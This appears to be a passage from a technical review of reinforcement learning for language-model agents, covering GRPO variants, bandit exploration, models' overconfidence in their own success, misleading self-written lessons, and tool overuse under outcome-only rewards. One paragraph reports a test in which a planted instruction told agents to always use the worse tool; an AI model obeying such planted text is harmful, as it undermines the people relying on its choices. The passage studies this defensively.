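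### Keeping rare correct answers

An update can raise a model's success rate and still make some correct solutions less likely. If a group contains only common solutions, training raises their probability, and a rare solution that the group missed can lose probability as a result. Let μ be the chance of any correct answer, τ the chance of a particular rare one, and N the number of rollouts. Plyusov and colleagues show that a group has contrast but misses the rare answer with probability

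(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The table shows this probability for μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, next to Plyusov and colleagues' results from training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The last two columns show the average share of math problems the model solved in one attempt and the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Rollouts per task | Update misses the rare answer | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
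|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 71% | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 66% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 44% | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 19% | 39.2% | 70.1% |

The attempts in a very small group often all get the same reward, so these groups change the model less, while large groups usually include the rare answer. Groups of intermediate size are therefore the most likely to change the model without including that answer. Before training, the model solved 10.9% of problems in one attempt and 70.5% within 256 attempts. Training with eight rollouts made it much more reliable but reduced the range of problems it could solve.

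Plyusov and colleagues' method, F-GRPO, multiplies all the advantages in a group by (1 − r̄)^γ, where r̄ is the fraction of rollouts that succeed and γ is usually 0.5. This cuts the advantages by 65% if seven of eight rollouts succeed, but by only 6% if one does. Trained this way with eight rollouts per group, the model solved 38.6% of problems in one attempt and 70.3% within 256 attempts. The share solved within 256 attempts rose in all nine combinations of model and training method they tested, by an average of 3.9 percentage points.

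Much of this gain may come from smaller updates. When the researchers lowered GRPO's learning rate to match the average reduction, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 64.1% to 69.2%, close to F-GRPO's 70.3%. The weighting seems to matter more on benchmarks outside math, where ordinary GRPO scored 55.9%, GRPO with the lower learning rate 57.9%, and F-GRPO 63.3%. In a maze experiment where each maze had one accepted route, GRPO's results over many attempts still fell during training, so lost alternatives are not the only reason for the decline.

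F-GRPO and SignBalance change the balance between tasks in opposite ways. The next table compares the advantages given to the one attempt in a group of eight whose outcome differs from the rest. It uses c = 1 for SignBalance, γ = 0.5 for F-GRPO, and a running estimate of 0.5 with no extra scaling for HA-DW.

| Method | One success among seven failures | One failure among seven successes |
|---|---|---|
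| GRPO | 2.65 | −2.65 |
| HA-DW | 3.85 | −3.85 |
| F-GRPO | 2.47 | −0.94 |
| SignBalance | 1.00 | −7.00 |

F-GRPO gives hard tasks more weight relative to easy ones, while SignBalance does the reverse. Both report improvements over GRPO, but on different tasks. A rare success is more likely to be a lucky guess on a multiple-choice test than on an open math problem, so neither weighting is likely to be best for both kinds of task.

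### When a wrong answer earns partial credit

When rewards have more than two levels, GRPO can make failures more likely, a problem that Garg and colleagues address. They trained models to judge which of two candidate solutions was correct, with rewards of −2, −1, 0.5 or 1. In one group, the average reward was −1.125, so GRPO reinforced a wrong judgment whose reward of −1 gave it an advantage of +0.125. In an early batch, 18% of rollouts were failures with positive advantages. This can't happen with rewards of 0 and 1, because a failure never scores above the group average.

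Their method, CoRPO, sets the baseline to zero whenever the group average is negative, so every wrong judgment has a negative advantage. GRPO learns nothing from a group of failures with identical rewards, whereas CoRPO lowers the probability of every rollout in the group. When the rollouts come from the current model, a fixed baseline doesn't change the average update, because the directions s average to zero. The effect therefore comes mainly from how the individual updates vary and accumulate. Garg and colleagues similarly argue that baselines mostly control how aggressive the updates are.

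CoRPO did slightly worse than GRPO on the kind of task used in training and better on the other kind, though by only 0.2 points after training on math. After training on code, CoRPO's average accuracy was 65.5% on code and 61.7% on math, compared with 67.1% and 60.2% for GRPO. After training on math, CoRPO scored 61.5% on math and 47.2% on code, compared with 63.0% and 47.0% for GRPO.

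## Do language-model agents learn well from a few tries?

Training changes a model's weights over thousands of rollouts, but a trained agent facing an unfamiliar task can usually learn only from the record in its context, which may cover just a few attempts. To use that record well, the agent has to try enough alternatives, judge its own chances of success, and avoid generalizing from one lucky or unlucky result. Researchers have tested these abilities separately and found large differences between models.

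### Trying enough alternatives

In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave language models simple bandit problems without training them for the task. The models didn't explore reliably, though careful prompting helped GPT-4, a leading model at the time. Models also did better when the prompt summarized each arm's trials and average reward than when it listed every past choice.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the causes in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters. Each model played 64 bandits for 50 rounds each and saw a list of its earlier choices and rewards before each new choice. With ten arms, when the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing, the two larger ones tried 65% of the arms on average and the smallest tried 40%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. An agent that chose at random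 would have tried 99%. The models rarely tried a new arm after the tenth round, because they kept choosing whichever arm had given the best rewards so far. With 20 arms, even the largest model tried only 45%.

The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, also copied the most frequent choice in its history. Schmied and colleagues generated histories of random choices and then repeated the last choice up to 100 times. The model chose the most frequent arm in 96% of cases, even when that arm gave low rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model did so in only 14%, but it was greedy instead. The researchers suspect that the copying comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to continue patterns in text.

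The largest model often worked out a better choice but didn't take it. The researchers told it to write down the UCB algorithm, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average reward, then to calculate each arm's value and act on the result. It identified the right arm in 87% of its answers. When it did, it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the arm with the highest value among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%.) These two choices differ only while some arms are untried, so the model was mostly passing over untried arms that ranked highest in its own calculation. Vatsa and Eiers found a similar gap in their coding task, where a model estimated probabilities well but chose badly.

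Trying few arms can be reasonable when the run is short. An agent with 20 arms and 50 rounds has little time to use what it learns, and in that setting the two larger models had lower regret than UCB. Schmied and colleagues call this an artifact of the short run, but a real agent may also get only a few dozen attempts, in which case short-run regret is what matters.

Forcing the agent to try every arm once at the start was the simplest remedy and worked best. The largest model then did almost as well as UCB, so it could use the evidence once it had it. Fine-tuning the smallest model with reinforcement learning raised the share of arms it tried by 12 percentage points. Adding a reward of 1 each time it tried a new arm during training raised the share further, from 50% to 70%.

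### Higher rewards, more abandoned arms

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained two Qwen 2.5 models on five-armed bandits, then examined how the models chose and how much they earned. One version learned from the payoffs, another learned to imitate written examples of UCB's calculations, and a third received a reward of 1 when its choice matched UCB's and 0 otherwise, with no guidance on how to reach that choice. Training runs lasted 50 rounds and test runs lasted 300.

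The table gives results for the larger, 7-billion-parameter model over 64 test runs. The last column counts the runs in which the agent never chose the best arm from round 150 on.

| Agent | Average reward per round | Rounds spent on the best arm | Runs that abandoned the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 16 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 3 |
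| Qwen, untrained | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0 |
| Qwen, trained on payoffs | 1.01 | 79.8% | 3 |
| Qwen, trained on examples of UCB | 1.05 | 81.3% | 4 |
| Qwen, rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 6 |

All three kinds of training raised the average reward, but each produced a model that sometimes abandoned the best arm for good. The average reward does not show such mistakes. Greedy choice earned as much as Thompson sampling, even though it abandoned the best arm in a quarter of the runs and Thompson sampling never abandoned it.

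The comparison with UCB is weaker evidence, because six runs against three could easily be chance. In the first 50 rounds, the untrained model chose the arm with the highest average only 49% of the time. An agent that chooses this loosely will keep trying every arm, so the model's clean record isn't a sign of good exploration.

Chen and colleagues found the source of the problem in the reasoning of the version rewarded for matching UCB. In 98% of its answers for this task, it used a formula that looks like UCB but isn't:

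average reward + C√(ln(n + 1)/n)

Here n is the number of times the model has chosen the arm and C is a constant. UCB uses ln t instead of ln(n + 1), where t counts all rounds, so an arm's bonus keeps growing while the arm isn't chosen. In the model's formula, the bonus stays the same during that time. With C = 0.5, the value the researchers used for UCB, an arm that the model has tried once keeps a bonus of 0.42 until the model tries it again. UCB's bonus for the same arm would rise from 0.76 in round 10 to 1.19 in round 300.

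Suppose one arm gives a reward of 0 on its only trial and another arm averages 1. UCB would try the first arm again around round 125, but the learned formula never would, another example of the hot stove effect. Training runs of 50 rounds were too short to show this difference. Learning the rest of the algorithm would also have added little reward. UCB itself chooses the arm with the highest average in 83% of the first 50 rounds, so a model that always chooses the arm with the highest average gets most of the reward.

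### How people explore

In *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave language models two bandit tasks that people had already done. In the simpler task, 45 people each played 20 games with two arms and ten rounds. In the harder one, 31 people played a single game with four arms and 300 rounds. Its average payoffs drifted over time, so an agent had to keep checking neglected arms in case they had improved. The models were from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and most did the tasks both with and without extended reasoning.

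To compare strategies, the researchers assumed that every agent chooses by softmax from the following value for each arm:

Q + φS + ρ (ρ counts only for the arm chosen last)

Q is the estimated payoff, S is the standard deviation of that estimate, and ρ is the pull toward repeating the last choice. The agent seeks out arms it is unsure about if φ is positive and avoids them if φ is negative. In the drifting task, the average person had a φ of about 0.88 and a ρ of about 5.4. That person treated an arm with an S of 5 points as about 4.4 points better than its estimated payoff, and added about 5.4 points to the arm they had chosen last.

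In the two-armed task, models without reasoning chose more randomly than people did. Reasoning made their choices less random and led them to seek out uncertain arms more. OpenAI's o3-mini, with its reasoning set to high, sought them out even more than people did. Reasoning helped less in the drifting task. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 still had a negative φ after writing out their reasoning, and models built for reasoning also had a φ well below people's. People had the lowest regret in this task, lower than even the standard bandit algorithms, though those algorithms assume that payoffs don't change.

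Each model played the drifting game only 15 times, and psychologists designed the formula for people, so the fitted values describe the models' behavior only roughly. All the bandit results above come from models released in 2025 or earlier, many of them small. They show how exploration can fail, but not how often it fails in the strongest models of 2026.

### Judging one's own chances

An agent may have to decide whether to attempt a task before choosing how to do it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate. More capable Claude models overestimated by less, but the other two families showed no such trend.

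The researchers then made failure costly. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task. The model could decline, or accept and earn a dollar for success and lose a dollar for failure. The expected profit from accepting is

P − (1 − P) = 2P − 1

which is the earlier utility formula with G = 2 and C = 1. A model that only wants to maximize profit should therefore accept whenever P is above 0.5. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting everything would earn nothing on average, and perfect judgment would earn 50 cents per contract. Each model went through 512 such sequences, with its earlier contracts, answers and results still in its context.

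Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more selective, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many it accepted and kept earning about nothing. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to make better decisions, but several models did not. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, although it is larger.

Every model remained overconfident to the end. After failing half of the tasks in their context, the models still estimated their chance of success at above 0.5 on average. Luck could explain this in a single sequence, because the standard error of a success rate after eight trials is 0.18, but not in an average over 512 sequences. A confident prior could explain it, because eight trials would move the estimate only partway toward the observed success rate.

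Profits rose mainly because the models accepted fewer contracts. They hardly improved at telling which tasks they could solve. But a model that declined half the contracts at random would still earn nothing, so the successful models must have had some of this ability from the start. Overconfidence had kept them from using it, because even the tasks they rated less likely to succeed seemed worth accepting.

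Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given the models' own estimates. The models were somewhat averse to risk, so a small drop in stated confidence led them to accept far fewer contracts. The main error in this experiment was therefore in P, whereas Gemma's main error in the UCB test was failing to act on a correct calculation. To decide on a contract, a model only has to compare its estimate with a threshold, while in a bandit it has to give weight to information that will be useful later.

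Overconfidence should be easier to unlearn than excessive pessimism, because a model that accepts too many contracts gets feedback when it fails. That pessimism could last, as in the hot stove effect, because the model gets no such feedback on contracts it declines.

The researchers had to switch off extended reasoning for these tests because a model could otherwise have solved a task while deciding whether to take it. They allowed reasoning in another experiment, which used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent fixes real problems in software projects. After each tool call, the agent estimated its chance of eventual success. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved, but it also rose slowly on those they failed. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked. Reasoning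 models did no better than the others.

### Training confidence on final outcomes

The pass-or-fail results that developers already collect for GRPO can also teach a model to state its chances. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had an agent state its confidence c, from 0 to 1, at every step of a task. Once the attempt ended, each step earned a reward of

1 − (c − Y)²

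where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This reward, based on the Brier score, is highest on average when the agent states the true probability. If P is 0.2, stating 0.2 earns 0.84 on average, stating 0.5 earns 0.75, and stating 0.9 earns only 0.35.

The main test used Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Hathidara measured calibration, which is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. To calculate the calibration error, Hathidara sorted the confidence estimates into ten ranges, found the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each range, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to ranges with more estimates. Training reduced this error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on which of four versions of the reward Hathidara used. In a control that rewarded the agent only for writing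 its confidence in the right format, the error stayed at 0.43.

Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but only 5.7% of steps belonged to a successful attempt, possibly because failed attempts ran longer. During training, the agent's average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. As Hathidara notes, an agent that always stated the overall success rate (here, 5.7% of steps) would have almost no calibration error. Its average squared error would be 0.057 × 0.943 = 0.054. The trained versions' squared errors ranged from 0.054, no better than this constant guess, to 0.044, about a fifth lower.

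To be useful for controlling an agent, confidence must also be higher in attempts that will succeed than in those that will fail. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. For the first three steps of an attempt, training raised the AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

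This gain came from the agent recognizing earlier which tasks it was likely to fail. It did not get detectably better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. The AUROC for that comparison was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it. Hathidara had chosen it in advance as the main test, and no version passed. A trained agent's confidence is therefore little help in deciding whether the current attempt has gone wrong and should be restarted.

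Training also didn't help much with choosing tasks. If the agent attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, it succeeded in 36% of attempts before training and 35% to 36% after. Its overall success rate on the chores stayed at about 20%.

The results were better in TextWorld, a set of text-based adventure games. There, training improved the agent's ability to tell good attempts from bad ones in the first few steps, but Hathidara found no gain when measuring over whole attempts. The agent's success rate rose from 15% to 26%. Hathidara trained each version only once on live tasks, so some of the differences between versions and between environments may be due to chance.

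### Turning one result into a lesson

Some agents write lessons for themselves after each task and read them before later ones. ReasoningBank, which Ouyang and colleagues introduced in 2025, has a language model write up to three lessons from an attempt. Each has a title, a sentence on when to use it, and a few sentences of advice. The model gets different instructions for successful and failed attempts. After a failure, it is told to work out why the attempt failed and how to prevent this in future, but if the cause was bad luck, there may have been nothing to prevent.

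A written lesson can also lose information that a success count keeps. If a tool has succeeded in 202 of 240 runs, one more failure lowers its success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%. A lesson written about that failure may leave out the 240 earlier runs, and an agent that reads it later may treat it as a general rule.

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested how far such lessons mislead the agent that reads them. Each of the 256 invented settings had a routine job, such as exporting sales records, and two tools that could do it at the same cost. One tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its past runs and the other in 50% to 70%, with at least 180 runs each. In a scripted run, an agent chose the better tool and failed because of a temporary error. A language model then wrote lessons from this run, using lightly adapted instructions from ReasoningBank.

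A fresh session of the same model read the lessons and named the tool it would use for the next run. It also had the full success record of both tools and the result of the previous run, so the lessons added no information about the tools. Nakayashiki ran the experiment on 11 models released by October 2026.

The models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when they read lessons from a chance failure, but in only 0.4% when they instead read an irrelevant note or lessons from a successful run with the same tool. The newest models can therefore compare two long success records almost perfectly, but advice based on a single failure can still lead them to choose the worse tool.

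The lessons had this effect only when the model also read that the previous run had failed. If the previous run had succeeded, the model chose the worse tool in only 0.2% of cases after reading the same lessons. This limits the harm. In the example with success rates of 84% and 60%, the better tool fails in 16% of runs, and each wrong choice afterward lowers the chance of success by 24 percentage points. If the lessons affect only the next run, the agent loses about 0.4 successes per 100 runs. Lessons could do more harm if they accumulated or if the agent could no longer see the success record, but Nakayashiki did not test either case.

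### When is it reasonable to switch tools?

Switching after a failure can be reasonable, because the tool may still be broken. In half of the settings, the record stated that failures were independent one-off events. The lessons raised the rate of worse choices by 4.2 percentage points in those settings, compared with 18.1 points in the settings where the record did not say whether failures were independent. Only the smaller effect is clearly an error, because in the other settings a careful agent might suspect a continuing fault, although the lessons gave it no new evidence of one.

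Lessons from lucky successes did almost no harm. After scripted runs in which the agent chose the worse tool and succeeded, the models chose that tool again in 0.4% of cases with the lessons and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. Nakayashiki suggests that the instruction for failures causes the difference, since it implies that something went wrong and calls for a remedy. The scripted runs also differed in that the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but not for choosing the worse one.

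Models varied widely around the average. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a run with the better one, whether they read the lessons or an irrelevant note. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna did so occasionally. For the other six models, the table shows the share of cases in which each chose the worse tool after a chance failure. The last two columns give the results when Nakayashiki changed the instructions for writing lessons.

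| Model | Irrelevant note | Original instructions | One instruction for all outcomes | Added advice on luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
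| Average of all 11 models | 0.4% | 11.6% | 3.1% | 7.5% |

The three sentences of added advice told the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. The other remedy gave the model the same instruction after successes as after failures, and told it to say so if nothing needed to change. This remedy lowered the average more, but it combined two changes, so the experiment can't show which one helped. Neither remedy helped Mistral Large 4 much.

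Both remedies make it easier to change nothing, so they might also keep an agent from learning that a tool has permanently stopped working. The experiment could not detect this risk because every failure in it was temporary and ignoring failures was always right.

The harm doesn't depend simply on whether a lesson recommends the worse tool by name. Claude Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67% of its lessons from failures and was not misled, while Grok 4.7 was misled without ever naming it. In three examples that Nakayashiki examined, the lesson advised switching tools after an error during a run, and the model applied that advice to its first choice in the next run. A lesson can therefore be sensible for the situation it describes and still mislead an agent that uses it elsewhere. Nakayashiki did not measure how often this happens.

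Nakayashiki also tested a planted instruction to always use the worse tool, with no reason given. Kimi K3 never followed it and Grok 4.7 followed it in only 4 of 1,024 cases, but lessons from chance failures misled both models. A developer who tests only whether an agent resists planted commands would miss this weakness.

Nakayashiki publicly registered the design and analysis before collecting results, so the main finding is unlikely to come from picking a favorable comparison afterward. But the experiment had no control note that only repeated that the run failed, so the effect of the advice can't be separated from the effect of reading about the failure twice. Each model also read only its own lessons, so it is unclear whether Qwen 3.8 Max writes worse lessons than Claude Opus 5.5 or is more easily misled by them. Language models did most of the design and analysis work, and nobody has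 yet repeated the study.

### Why the same agent can learn different things

In a longer run, an early lesson can change which tool an agent uses, and therefore which results it sees and which lessons it writes next. Two copies of an agent that differ only in early luck may then come to behave differently. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested two methods that improve an agent through written memories. According to Nakayashiki's summary, performance varied widely between repeated runs and depended on the order of the tasks, and mistakes in judging whether an attempt had succeeded led to false memories.

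Other studies that Nakayashiki cites describe how such mistakes spread. Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that agents closely follow the past experiences they retrieve, so an error in memory carries over to later tasks. Asadolahi and colleagues (2026) found that agents that score their own attempts tend to overrate failed ones and then reuse them as examples.

This variation makes it hard to tell whether a method for writing lessons works. Suppose an agent's final score has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs. If a developer runs the agent once with memory and once without, the difference in scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so an apparent gain of 5 points is weak evidence that memory helps. With ten runs of each, the standard error falls to 2.2 points. The developer should also shuffle the tasks between runs, because ten runs in the same order could all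 benefit from the same favorable order.

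## Why does rewarding only the outcome make an agent neglect cost?

Suppose a coding agent can test its work with a one-minute check or a ten-minute test suite, and it runs the full suite even after trivial changes. If it does this because it neglects cost, the neglect has four possible causes.

| Source of cost-blindness | In this example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost is absent from the objective | The reward depends only on whether the final code works | Subtract a charge for time from the reward |
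| The agent doesn't observe the cost | Its record shows test results but no times | Add the times to the record |
| The agent mispredicts the cost | It expects the full suite to take two minutes | Give it more or better data on times |
| The agent knows the cost but doesn't act on it | It correctly expects ten minutes and runs the suite anyway | Change how it turns estimates into choices |

Rewarding only the outcome leaves cost out of the objective. It can also lead to the other three problems, because an agent that gains nothing by saving time has no reason to learn how long its actions take or to use that knowledge. But an agent that takes cost into account can still run too many tests if it overestimates how much they improve its chance of success.

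### When a costly action is worth taking

Let R be the reward for success and λ the price of one unit of cost, measured in the same unit as R. An action with success probability P and cost C then has a utility of RP − λC, which is the earlier formula with the price written separately. A costly action with P₁ and C₁ is better than a cheap one with P₀ and C₀ if

RP₁ − λC₁ > RP₀ − λC₀

which rearranges to

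P₁ − P₀ > (λ/R)(C₁ − C₀)

If R is 1 and each tool call carries a penalty of 0.02, an action that uses nine more calls has to raise the success probability by more than 0.18. If λ is zero, calls carry no penalty, so any increase in success probability justifies any number of extra calls. For example, one extra success in 10,000 attempts would justify a thousand more calls per attempt.

If a failure earns a negative reward, R is the difference between the rewards for success and failure. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) derives a similar condition for a video agent trained with GRPO and a penalty for using each tool. If even the most helpful tool improves accuracy too little to offset the smallest penalty, answering directly earns more reward on average.

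The condition also determines what training reinforces. Suppose a model calls a tool in some share of its attempts and otherwise answers directly. On average, training raises that share if R(P₁ − P₀) − λ(C₁ − C₀) is positive and lowers it if this is negative. With λ at zero, training increases the use of a tool that helps even slightly and reduces the use of a tool that hurts. If the tool makes no difference to success, training doesn't change the share on average, so the model may keep its initial habit. In the default Blocks World model, by contrast, every strategy counted as successful and only cost mattered.

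An outcome-only reward still reflects any cost that causes failure. If an agent fails whenever it exceeds 16 tool calls, it has a reason to stay within that limit but no reason to prefer 2 calls to 15.

### How a missing cost gives luck more influence

Suppose two actions both succeed 80% of the time, but one uses 1 tool call and the other uses 10. The agent tries each action eight times. If it compares only the number of successes, the 10-call action looks better in 37% of cases and ties in another 25%. An agent that breaks ties at random will therefore choose the 10-call action half the time.

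If each call carries a penalty of 0.02 of a success, the action that uses more calls looks better only when it succeeds at least two more times than the other. This happens in 17% of cases. Each time the agent mistakenly chooses that action, it loses 0.18 in utility, because the action's true utility is 0.60 and the other's is 0.78.

More trials help only an agent that counts cost. After 80 trials of each action, the costly action looks better in about 0.2% of cases when the agent is charged for the cost, and in 46% when it isn't. The two actions have equal success rates, so without the charge, which one looks better still depends on luck.

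Adding costly options makes the problem worse because of the same selection bias that inflates the best of several estimates. If the agent tries one low-cost action and nine costly ones eight times each, at least one costly action looks better than the low-cost one in 77% of cases without the charge and 44% with it.

### Tool calls on easy problems

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) look for this kind of waste in language models. They define tool overuse as calling a tool when the model already knows enough to answer correctly, or when the call provides no new information. This definition doesn't include the call's price.

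Their main test used GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school math problems, and a tool that runs Python code. Each of 16 models first attempted every problem eight times without the tool. A problem counted as easy for a model if at least half of those attempts succeeded. The models then attempted the problems again with the tool available.

| Models | Calls per easy problem | Calls per hard problem | Accuracy on easy problems without the tool | Accuracy on easy problems with the tool |
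|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used through an API, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 93.2% | 86.4% |
| Trained with RLVR to use tools | 1.42 | 1.57 | 93.2% | 89.9% |
| Other open models | 0.86 | 0.93 | 95.8% | 81.3% |

The models called the tool almost as often on easy problems as on hard ones, and their accuracy on easy problems fell. This comparison is slightly biased against the tool because Zeng and colleagues used the same eight attempts to select the easy problems and to measure accuracy without the tool, so some problems counted as easy through luck. Combining the easy and hard problems removes this bias. The paper gives the size of both groups for 15 models, and 13 of those were still less accurate with the tool over the whole test.

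Something about the setup with tools other than the calls themselves, such as the longer prompt, probably caused part of this loss. GPT-5.2's accuracy on easy problems fell by 4.3 points, although it made only 0.10 calls per problem. At most a tenth of its attempts can have included a call, so for calls to explain the whole drop, more than 40% of those attempts would have had to change from a right answer to a wrong one.

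The researchers also suggest that RLVR training makes overuse worse, because models trained with it made 65% more calls on easy problems than the other open models. But the difference comes from one model, ReTool-32B, which made 3.09 calls per easy problem. The other three RLVR models averaged 0.87, almost exactly the same as the open models trained without RLVR.

### Does the reward cause the extra calls?

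Better evidence comes from following models as they train. Zeng and colleagues taught three Qwen2.5 models from examples to use Python, then trained them on math problems with DAPO and an outcome-only reward. During this second stage, the 7-billion-parameter model's tool turns per problem on the AIME math competition rose from 2.2 to 6.8.

Some of the added calls were probably useful. The original 7B model solved 10% of the 2024 AIME problems with 1.4 calls each, and the trained version solved 40% with 4.5. The researchers estimated a reasonable maximum from the number of calls in correct attempts before reinforcement learning, and they argue that the trained models exceeded it. But that maximum may be too low for problems the models could solve only after training.

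They then continued training with a penalty. A wrong answer still earned −1, but a correct answer earned 1 minus 0.05 for each call, up to 16 calls. A correct answer with 16 calls still earned 0.2, so the model never gained by giving up a correct answer to save calls. If an attempt with one call succeeds 80% of the time, the call increases the expected reward only if it raised the chance of success by more than 2 percentage points. At a success rate of 20%, the threshold is half a point, because the penalty applies only to correct answers.

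The table compares the final models. Accuracy is the average over GSM8K and the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

| Model | Calls, outcome-only reward | Calls, with penalty | Accuracy, outcome-only reward | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 5.1 | 1.7 | 51.9% | 50.8% |
| 32B | 2.6 | 1.1 | 68.6% | 69.1% |

The paper reports reductions in calls of 66.7% and 60.7%. The second figure uses a starting value of 2.8 calls, but the values for the three tests average 2.6, so the reduction would be 58%. The clearest result is on GSM8K, where the 7B model's calls fell from 2.2 to 0.3 per problem and its accuracy stayed at 92%. On the 2024 AIME, its accuracy fell from 40.0% to 35.8%, but that test has only 30 problems. Penalties can do more harm than this. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that OTC, an earlier method of penalizing calls, consistently lost accuracy in its comparison.

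Besides adding the penalty, the researchers increased the group size to 32 rollouts for this run, while the appendix lists 16 for their DAPO training. The run also started from models that had already finished outcome-only training, so these models received extra training.

An experiment in the appendix was meant to test group size, but it also changed the sampling temperature. Models trained with groups of 8, 16 and 32 rollouts made 4.8, 5.1 and 4.7 calls per problem. The paper doesn't make clear which reward they were trained with. Group size has little effect on calls if the reward was outcome-only, but if it included the penalty, the result contradicts the main finding, because these models made about as many calls as the one trained without a penalty.

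The penalty is still the most likely reason for the drop, because larger groups mainly make updates less noisy, and outcome-only training had been increasing the number of calls. But a penalty can reduce calls whatever made them increase, so the drop doesn't prove that the missing penalty caused the earlier rise.

*ASTRA* (2026) tests more cleanly how rewards affect tool use, by comparing training runs with the same starting model, data and settings but different rewards. When the reward measured only how much of the task the agent completed, the number of turns grew until training collapsed. When it measured only how many of the calls were useful, turns dropped sharply. However, the agent earned partial credit for each part of the task, so extra calls gave it more chances to earn credit. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) points to the same incentive in rewards for matching a list of required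 calls. A single pass-or-fail reward doesn't encourage extra calls in this way.

### The same reward can reduce tool use

Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, found the opposite of Zeng's result. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to zoom in on parts of an image and trained it, also with DAPO, on questions about the positions of objects in space. The reward depended only on the answer. The share of attempts that used the zoom tool fell from about 20% to about 2%, while accuracy rose to 59.2%.

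The researchers had left out attempts that ran over the turn limit instead of counting them as failures, which removed one hidden penalty for using the tool. They saw a similar decline with a larger set of training questions. A model that could never use the tool reached 58.1%, so the tool made little difference to the final result. *ToolVision* (2026) likewise describes outcome-only rewards as suppressing exploration of visual tools.

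Both results are consistent with a reward that doesn't penalize tool use. Running Python code can greatly improve a model's chances of getting a hard calculation right, so training reinforces it. Zooming in on an image may help little with a question about the whole scene, and a model that uses the tool badly may do worse with it than without it. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) finds that outcome-only training mainly reduces the harm from zooming, and less reliably teaches models to correct wrong answers by zooming.

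How often an agent uses tools also depends on the habits it starts with. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained only for accuracy stayed near one tool call per question. Another model, first trained with a reward for good tool use, kept making three to five calls per question in the next stage, which did not reward tool use.

A strong habit can also keep an agent from discovering the alternative. In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images using code and search. With ordinary GRPO, the model used tools 98% of the time, compared with 2% when they added a separate reward for using fewer tool calls among correct answers. The second version was also more accurate on all five tests they compared, by 1.1 to 3.1 points.

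An accuracy-only reward can fail to favor fewer tool calls even when fewer calls would improve accuracy, because the model rarely tries answering without a tool. When 98% of rollouts use a tool, 72% of groups of 16 contain no rollout without one, so those groups give no evidence about how well the model would do by answering directly. This is the exploration problem again. A penalty for calls helps because it favors any correct rollout that uses fewer of them.

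### When calls make the answer worse

The lack of a penalty for tool calls can't by itself explain why models call a tool that lowers their accuracy. If P₁ is below P₀, the extra calls aren't worthwhile even without a penalty. An agent that judged both probabilities correctly and acted on them would answer directly, so a model that keeps calling the tool must be making some other error.

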